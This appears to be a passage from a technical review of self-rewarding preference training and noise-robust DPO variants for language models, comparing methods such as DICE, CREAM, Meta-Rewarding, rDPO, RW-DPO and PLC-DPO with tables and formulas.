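Without the length penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The researchers set α so that this difference was close to zero. They also mixed in pairs from the original preference data to keep the model from training only on its own labels. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval for two models already trained with DPO.

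| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| More DPO on the original pairs, two rounds | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Written grades, first round | 15.4% | 20.3% |
| Written grades, second round | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| DICE, first round | 19.0% | 25.1% |
| DICE, second round | 20.7% | 27.6% |

Much of DICE's lead over written grades seems to come from the length penalty. With Zephyr, the implicit reward alone reached 13.3% in the first round, less than the written grades did. Adding the penalty raised this to 18.9%, and also adding the original pairs raised it to 19.0%. A similar correction might have helped the written grades too.

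The implicit reward's labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 69.8% of 500 pairs. A separate reward model trained on the same preference data agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%. This appears to contradict Swamy and colleagues, who found ordinary reward models more accurate than implicit rewards on held-out preferences. But the 500 pairs came from DICE's own training set, where each pair contains the responses that the length-corrected implicit reward ranked highest and lowest, so they were probably easier for the implicit reward than random pairs.

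The score can also transfer preferences from one language to another. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with a Llama 3 model trained on English preference data. To score a Spanish response, they computed its log-ratio given the English version of the instruction, with an added request to answer in Spanish. Across Spanish, Russian, German and French, 65% of the resulting labels matched GPT-4o's judgments. Agreement fell to 56% when the instruction was in the original language, and to 47% when the responses were first translated into English. A separate multilingual reward model reached 62%, but with 100 pairs per language, the difference from 65% is too small to show which method is better.

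Two rounds of training on these labels, with an added supervised term on the chosen responses, raised win rates by an average of 12.7 percentage points. With length correction, the gain was 6.0 points.

### Agreement among samples

For a question with a short answer, a model can sample many solutions and treat the most common final answer as correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this score with online DPO. The model wrote 32 solutions for each question. Solutions with the most common answer became chosen responses, and the others became rejected ones. The model trained on the test questions without their correct answers.

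The label can be wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because the 32 samples happen to favour a less likely answer. More samples help only with the second problem. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 5 samples is then right 68% of the time, and the majority of 31 samples about 87%. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, these figures fall to 32% and 13%, so extra samples make a wrong label more likely.

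The paper's method, PC-Dr.DPO, aims to make smaller updates on questions with a weak majority. After the first step, it also weights each vote by an implicit reward, the solution's log-ratio between the last two models. The researchers tested it with five models on six benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy over 32 samples per question on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, and on the much harder AIME 2025.

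| Model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.7% | 62.9% | 0.8% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% | 73.3% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.0% | 80.3% | 6.1% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 73.2% | 78.2% | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.3% | 58.4% | 0.3% | collapsed |

Both collapses occurred where the starting model was almost never right, so the majority answer was nearly always wrong. The successful AIME runs suggest that training improves scores mostly by turning the model's majority answer into its only answer. AIME has 30 problems, so 3.3% is one problem and 13.3% is four. An average over 32 samples would rarely be this close to a whole number of problems unless the model now gave the same answer almost every time. On another set of competition problems, the initial majority vote had already solved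 most of the problems that the trained model solved, but a few were new.

The paper reports that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Of those 24, it was better in 18 and tied in 4, and the remaining 2 were AIME 2025 runs in which every method collapsed. Majority voting itself seems to matter more than the refinements. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 63.5% to 71.4% with ordinary vote counts, and to 73.3% with weighted votes.

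The choice of score had a larger effect on stability. RENT, which rewards the model's certainty in its own output, collapsed in 11 of the 30 runs. TTRL, which uses majority votes with reinforcement learning, collapsed in 3.

### Errors and similarity over repeated rounds

A small error in a self-generated score can grow with each round of training. For example, suppose the score is the response's log-probability under the current model, which is also the reference model. By the formula for the best policy, each round at β = 1 then squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If the model slightly prefers a wrong answer at the start, each round strengthens that preference.

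| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Third answer | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.001 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.14 | below 0.001 | 0.75 |

In the first round, the wrong answer's score is only 0.22 higher than the right one's, but the wrong answer is the chosen response in every pair that contains both. Training on these pairs makes the wrong answer more likely, and its lead in score doubles to 0.45 in the second round and again to 0.89 in the third. If the right answer had started at 0.50, the same process would have raised it to 0.86. The last column shows that as the model becomes more certain over the rounds, more pairs contain the same answer twice, and these pairs can't teach the model which answer is better.

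Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse this log-probability score. Their measure of the starting model is the average of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely response. If that response has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.5, the value is about a million. They call a round a failure on a prompt if the most likely response still has a probability of at most 0.5. Writing κ for their measure, $|\Pi|$ for the number of models that training can choose from and $n$ for the number of samples, they prove that in a worst case the failure rate after one round is at least of the order of

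$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

A single round therefore cannot reliably fix a very uncertain model. Over repeated rounds, the influence of the starting model fades exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Fu and colleagues present this as an explanation of why self-rewarding succeeds, but it explains how the process can become stable, not why the answers should improve. In the example, the wrong answer counts as a success from the first round. The theory also doesn't cover written grades, which can be wrong in ways unrelated to the model's certainty.

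Written grades can drift too. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Llama 3 8B graded responses and then compared pairs of its own judgements to pick the better one. The judgement with the higher grade won 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these comparisons raised the average grade for a fixed set of responses from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When nearly every response gets close to full marks, the grades can no longer separate good responses from better ones.

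Responses within pairs also grow more similar in practice. The Temporal Self-Rewarding paper found that over four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its initial size. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more alike. The paper argues that the DPO gradient vanishes as the responses converge, because its two terms cancel. The gradient had not vanished in this experiment, since the length-corrected win rate still rose from 17.5% to 19.9% in the last round. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that training on pairs of similar responses can also make good responses less likely.

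### Keeping older models in the loop

CREAM checks the current model against the previous one by having both rank the same five responses to each prompt by implicit reward. If they agree on the order of 8 of the 10 pairs, the agreement rate is 0.8. CREAM averages this rate over all prompts and uses the average as the soft label for every pair, which gives the reward gap a finite target.

The table shows average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics benchmarks for Llama 3 8B, which scored 80.2% after supervised fine-tuning. The self-rewarding baseline also labels pairs by implicit reward.

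| Preference round | Self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

Plain self-rewarding improved the model once and then made it steadily worse. CREAM's gains stopped after the third round, but the model lost only about one point afterwards. With the weaker Llama 2 7B, self-rewarding lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%.

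It is less clear that measuring agreement is what helps. The researchers also tried fixed soft labels from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2, and the best reached 81.3% in the second round with Llama 3. CREAM applies one rate to the whole data set, so one of the fixed values should have been within about 0.1 of it. A difference of two points is surprisingly large for such a small change and may partly reflect variation between runs. (The paper also gives CREAM's first agreement rate as 0.73 in one table and 0.39 in another. A soft label of 0.39 would favour the lower-ranked response.)

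Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the chosen and rejected responses different by taking them from different models. It takes the rejected response from the initial model if that model produced the lowest-graded one. It also trains a temporary model for one extra round and uses that model's best response as the chosen one if it earns a higher grade. Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-corrected win rate of 27.9% after two such rounds, compared with 19.9% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with a similar amount of computation. Without the temporary model, it reached 25.7% after four rounds, so the older rejected responses account for most of the gain.

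This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the initial model. But the method's benefit varied by model. It raised the length-corrected win rate from 21.5% to 34.0% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 35.6% to 38.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, and had almost no effect on Llama 3.2 3B. Rejected responses from an old model may also become very unlikely under the current policy, which is when Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is strongest.

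### Training the judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* aims to improve the model's grading. The model judges each response 11 times, and for each prompt the method selects the response whose grades vary most. The model then compares the judgements of that response in pairs. The best and worst judgements form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs along with the usual pairs of responses. To limit response length, the method uses the shortest response whose grade is close to the highest as the chosen one, and the longest response whose grade is close to the lowest as the rejected one.

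Over four rounds, Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the average response stayed at about 2,000 characters. Self-rewarding with the same length control but without judge training reached 35.5%. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds because its biases kept growing.

The model's judging improved only slightly. The final model agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of the 170 pairs for which GPT-4 had a consistent preference, compared with 56.0% for the original model. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance. Agreement was higher, at 64.5%, when the model picked what it considered the best and worst of seven responses. Selecting only the extremes may be enough for progress even when the judge is poor at ordinary comparisons.

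### Self-generated and external scores

Replacing the self-generated score with an external one does not always help. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tried a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model, and the win rate after the first round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% using the model's own grades. The researchers suspect that the reward model favoured long responses. In the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments, a 6-billion-parameter external judge did about as well as the model's own grades, and a 13-billion-parameter one did clearly better.

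The CREAM experiments suggest that the value of an external score depends on the starting model. The researchers tested a separate reward model and gave it the correct answers from the benchmarks' training data. After two rounds, Llama 3 reached 82.1% with these external scores and 83.4% with CREAM. Llama 2 reached 59.4% with the external scores and 50.5% with CREAM.

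## Wrong labels and weights for reliability

Developers can also use a model's own scores to check labels that came from elsewhere. Some labels in preference data favour the worse response, and plain DPO trains on them as if they were right. Some DPO variants assume one error rate for the whole data set. Newer ones use the policy's reward gaps to estimate which labels are wrong, then weaken or reverse them. In a 2026 test, two of these newer methods did as well with 30% of the labels flipped as with none, though probably not mainly because they found the flipped labels.

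### Strength and reliability

The strength of a preference is how much better one response is than the other. The reliability of a label is the probability that it records the preference correctly. Suppose one response names Paris as the capital of France and the other names Lyon. The preference is very strong, but the label is unreliable if the annotator clicked through the task without reading. If two good summaries differ only in one awkward phrase, the preference is weak, but the label is reliable if the annotator read both and recorded the choice carefully.

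Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, express strength as logit η, where η is the probability that a response wins when labels contain no errors. If errors flip a share ε of the labels, the response wins with probability

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\eta + \varepsilon\,(1-\eta)$$

With η = 0.9 and an error rate of ε = 0.2, $q$ is 0.74, and the best reward gap for plain DPO falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A weaker preference of η = 0.74 with no errors would produce the same distribution of votes. Even unlimited votes on one pair therefore can't separate the strength of the preference from the reliability of the labels without a known error rate or information from other pairs.

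*ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels, from both human and model annotators. That range includes ambiguous preferences, so the share of plain errors is probably lower.

Ambiguous pairs can harm training even when no label is wrong. Two equally good responses should have a reward gap of zero, but training on a single label always pushes the gap away from zero. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* reports that adding near-ties to translation and summarisation data lowered plain DPO's performance at nearly every level of KL divergence. Two variants that explicitly model the probability of a tie avoided this drop.

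### One error rate for every pair

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It gives every pair the soft label 1 − ε:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

As with any soft label, the target gap is finite (1.39 at ε = 0.2), which limits the damage a wrong label can do.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the loss for the opposite label where cDPO adds it:

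$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The rDPO loss removes the effect of flipped labels on average. Let $L$ be the DPO loss for the correct label and $L'$ the loss for the opposite one. The rDPO loss is $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$ when the label is right and $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L' - \varepsilon L}{1-2\varepsilon}$ when it is flipped. These cases have probabilities $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so in the expected loss the $L'$ terms cancel and $L$ remains.

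The table shows where the average loss is lowest for the earlier pair, with η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2.

| Training | Best reward gap |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 2.20 |
| DPO, noisy labels | 1.05 |
| cDPO, noisy labels | 0.59 |
| rDPO, noisy labels | 2.20 |

cDPO moves the gap further from its clean value than plain DPO does. The votes already contain 20% flips, and the soft label adds another 20%. cDPO protects against overconfidence in single labels, but it doesn't undo the bias that flips cause.

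rDPO undoes the bias at a cost. Its gradient weight is $\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, so at ε = 0.2 it never falls below 0.33. For a pair with one label, the loss has no lower limit and the pair keeps pushing, much as in Rafailov and colleagues' unlikelihood baseline. Wrong labels also push harder than in plain DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis implies that rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

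The researchers tested the losses on film reviews with GPT-2-large, flipping 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, rDPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, plain DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards, so almost all the noise came from the flips, as rDPO assumes. In real data the error rate is unknown, so they suggest tuning it by cross-validation.

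Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object that errors depend on the content. Annotators may make more mistakes on long or confusing responses, for example. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards. It puts that rate into the likelihood of the recorded label:

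$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This loss treats strongly contradicted labels very differently from cDPO and rDPO, even at the same flip rate. The table shows the gradient weights at ε = 0.2.

| Loss | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| FA-DPO | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

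At a gap of −4, the policy assigns a very low probability to the label being correct. Plain DPO and rDPO still push the policy strongly toward the label, while FA-DPO gives the label almost no weight. If the estimated flip rate exceeds 0.5, FA-DPO reverses the update.

### How RW-DPO weights each pair

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate each pair's reliability without modelling it from features such as length. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and models the probability of its recorded label as

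$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

At $w = 1$ this is plain DPO. At $w = 1/2$ the probability is 0.5 for any policy, so the pair has no effect on training. At $w = 0$ the label is treated as reversed. An ordinary multiplier can also shrink a pair's update to zero, but it can't reverse the update.

If the weights were free, the best fit would set $w$ to 0 for every pair the policy contradicts and to 1 for every other pair. Almost any policy would then fit the data well. RW-DPO prevents this with a penalty on $u = -\log w$:

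$$\lambda u - \frac{u^2}{2a} \quad \text{for } u \le a\lambda, \qquad \frac{a\lambda^2}{2} \quad \text{for larger } u$$

The penalty is zero for a trusted pair and rises steeply at first, so a mild disagreement leaves $w$ at exactly 1. It then levels off, so a full reversal has a finite cost. Training goes as follows:

1. Train with plain DPO for a short time, so that the reward gaps carry some information. In the language-model test this took the first 7% of the updates.
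2. Divide each pair's reward gap by a robust measure of the spread of recent gaps. The result, $z$, is negative when the policy disagrees with the label.
3. Keep $w = 1$ if $z$ is above a cut-off, and otherwise lower $w$ according to the penalty.
4. Update the policy with the new weights, then repeat the last two steps on the next batch.

The cut-off in the language-model test was −0.85. With the paper's settings, $w$ is 0.90 at $z = -1$, 0.64 at $z = -2$ and 0.55 at $z = -4$. It never falls below about 0.54, so RW-DPO didn't reverse any labels in this test.

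Still, a weight of 0.64 is a large change, because 0.5 means no influence. If a pair has a reward gap of −1 and the spread is 0.5, so that $z = -2$, RW-DPO lowers the pair's gradient weight from 0.73 under plain DPO to about 0.12.

### How PLC-DPO treats the same pair

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, sort pairs into three states, which they call clean, flip and tie. Each state has its own loss:

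| State | Loss | Effect on the reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −log σ(m) | Widens it in favour of the chosen response |
| Flip | −log σ(−m) | Widens it in favour of the rejected response |
| Tie | log(1 + e^\|m\|) | Pulls it towards zero |

PLC-DPO mixes these losses according to the standardised reward gap. A gap far above average favours the clean state, a gap far below average favours the flip state, and a gap near the average gives the tie state more weight. The method starts with plain DPO and later replaces part of the DPO loss with the mixture, using more of the mixture when one state clearly dominates.

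PLC-DPO subtracts the average gap before dividing by the spread, and RW-DPO does not. Suppose the average gap is 1 and the spread is 1. PLC-DPO then gives a pair with a gap of 0.5 a standardised gap of −0.5 and counts this as evidence that the label is flipped, even though the policy agrees with the label. RW-DPO leaves such a pair at full weight.

In Cho and colleagues' own tests, PLC-DPO averaged a 60.5% win rate against DPO across 57 combinations of data set, model and benchmark. The next-best method, rDPO, averaged 55.5%. With Qwen2.5 7B, PLC-DPO was about level with DPO on two fairly clean data sets. After the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, PLC-DPO won 72.3% and 69.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same flipped data.

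An ablation with a 1.5-billion-parameter model suggests that the reversed loss matters. The average win rate was 59.0% for the full method, 51.6% without the flip state and 57.6% without the tie state. Removing the initial DPO phase and the confidence rule lowered the average to 48.9%. The researchers reported this ablation only for the four test sets with the clearest trend, so the differences may be smaller elsewhere.

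### A test with flipped labels

Luo and colleagues compared the methods using Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. They flipped 0% to 30% of the labels at random and trained for two epochs with β = 0.01 and three seeds. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They then used a reward model to compare each policy's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on the unflipped labels. The table shows win rates, with ties counted as half a win.

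| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | not run | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | not run | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO did worse than plain DPO, as the calculation of the best reward gaps would suggest, and rDPO recovered only part of the loss. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO stayed above clean-label DPO throughout. With no flipped labels, PLC-DPO was one point ahead of RW-DPO, which is more than either method varied between seeds. At the other flip rates, the differences between them are within that variation.

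RW-DPO lowered the weight of only about 30% of the pairs with flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. Of the pairs it down-weighted, 24% had flipped labels at the lowest flip rate and 50% at the highest. PLC-DPO applied its correction almost equally to flipped and unflipped pairs, but it performed just as well.

The PLC-DPO figure may understate how well the method works. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the final policy, which had already trained on the wrong labels, whereas their figures for RW-DPO come from weights used during training. Cho and colleagues measured PLC-DPO's flip scores during training, with 20% of the labels flipped. A randomly chosen flipped pair received a higher score than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

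Even so, the win rates seem to depend on more than detecting errors. With no labels flipped, RW-DPO scored 48.8% and PLC-DPO 48.5% after one epoch, compared with 37.8% for DPO. A second epoch raised DPO to 50.0%, so it may have been undertrained after the first. Weakening the pairs that the policy contradicts could speed up training, because those pairs push against the direction in which the policy is already moving. Luo and colleagues report no DPO run with a higher learning rate or more epochs, either of which would test this explanation.

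The policies' accuracy on held-out clean preferences is also evidence against better error correction as the main cause. With 30% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 61.2% for RW-DPO and 61.0% for PLC-DPO, but 65.3% for DPO. cDPO had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, and the lowest win rate.

### What a single label can reveal

Some errors are undetectable even for a perfect judge of quality. Suppose the judge knows the true reward gap $d$ between two responses, and a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed. The best rule is to call the label reversed whenever it favours the lower-reward response. But under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators sometimes really do prefer that response, so the rule is wrong with probability

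$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This is 27% at $d = 1$ and 1.8% at $d = 4$. Among 10,000 pairs with a gap of 4, the rule would misclassify about 180. Luo and colleagues prove that all the flips can be identified reliably if each of the $n$ pairs has a gap somewhat above $\log n$. For 10,000 pairs, $\log n$ is 9.2, which corresponds to a win rate of 99.99%, and real preferences are rarely that clear.

Flipped labels are usually less common than intact ones, which makes it riskier to suspect that a label is flipped. The table shows what share of the labels favouring the lower-reward response would actually be flipped, and the precision of RW-DPO's flags in the language-model test.

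| Share of labels flipped | Perfect judge, d = 1 | Perfect judge, d = 4 | RW-DPO's flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 86% | 24% |
| 20% | 40% | 93% | 40% |
| 30% | 54% | 96% | 50% |

RW-DPO's precision is close to what a perfect judge would achieve on pairs with a gap of 1. The match may be a coincidence, since the true gaps are unknown and RW-DPO flags only some of the labels it disagrees with. But the comparison shows that low precision doesn't have to come from a poor policy. These figures may also understate how useful the flags are, because UltraFeedback's original labels contain errors. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of them.

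In simulations where only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels, and 91% of the labels it flagged had been flipped. With settings that allow full reversal, at least 98% of the labels it reversed had been flipped. Reversing labels is therefore reasonable when errors look like careless clicks on easy pairs, but much riskier when most errors are in pairs whose responses are close in quality.

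### When the policy judges its own labels

Reliability weights that come from the policy's reward gaps are circular. If the policy wrongly favours long answers, a correct label that prefers a short answer looks like an error. Plain DPO gives such a pair its largest gradient weight because the policy ranks it wrongly. RW-DPO gives the pair less weight, which weakens the correction to the policy. Self-rewarding training has a similar problem because early errors can grow from round to round.

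The likelihood alone can't rule out a policy with all its preferences reversed, because reversing every label and replacing every $w$ with $1 - w$ leaves the likelihood unchanged. Luo and colleagues give two replies. First, training starts from a DPO fit to the recorded labels, which normally learns the correct direction of preference if most labels are correct. Second, the penalty counts against distrusting labels, so it favors a solution that reverses a few labels over one that reverses most of them.

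These replies work when errors are random, because random flips mainly weaken the learned preferences, but they can fail when errors are tied to a feature of the responses. Suppose the better response is always the more accurate one, but annotators choose by the sum of accuracy and length. If differences in accuracy and length are independent and follow the same normal distribution, 25% of the labels are wrong. Because every label still fits the annotators' rule, DPO learns that rule, the policy's preferences match the labels, and RW-DPO leaves every weight at 1.

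Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their simulations show a milder version of it. When label flips depended on an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution, the average angle between the learned and true preference directions was 34 degrees for DPO and 32 degrees for RW-DPO. Training on the correct labels reduced the angle to 9 degrees. With 40% of the labels flipped, both methods were off by more than 58 degrees.

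Cho and colleagues also tried to limit circularity. PLC-DPO applies less than 2% of its total correction in the first fifth of training. Extending the initial DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training barely changed how well the method detected flipped labels, which suggests that early mistakes did not reinforce themselves. Its flip scores also predicted where a separate reward model disagreed with the original labels. But that reward model is from the same family as the main judge of the trained policies, so a shared bias could affect both results. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the main judge gave PLC-DPO a win rate against DPO of 61% on AlpacaEval 2 and 77% on another chat test. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the win rates were 57% and 61%.

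Qu and colleagues use a signal that doesn't depend on preference labels. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, then train a small network to weight the pairs so that the policy's preferences stay the same for both versions of the prompt. They report the clearest gains at medium and high noise rates. The method could help with preferences that depend on the wording of the prompt, but a policy that always favours the longer answer would also have the same preferences for both versions.

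Luo and colleagues' language-model test used randomly flipped labels, which favour RW-DPO. A harder test would flip labels according to a feature such as length and check whether the policy still learns the original preference.
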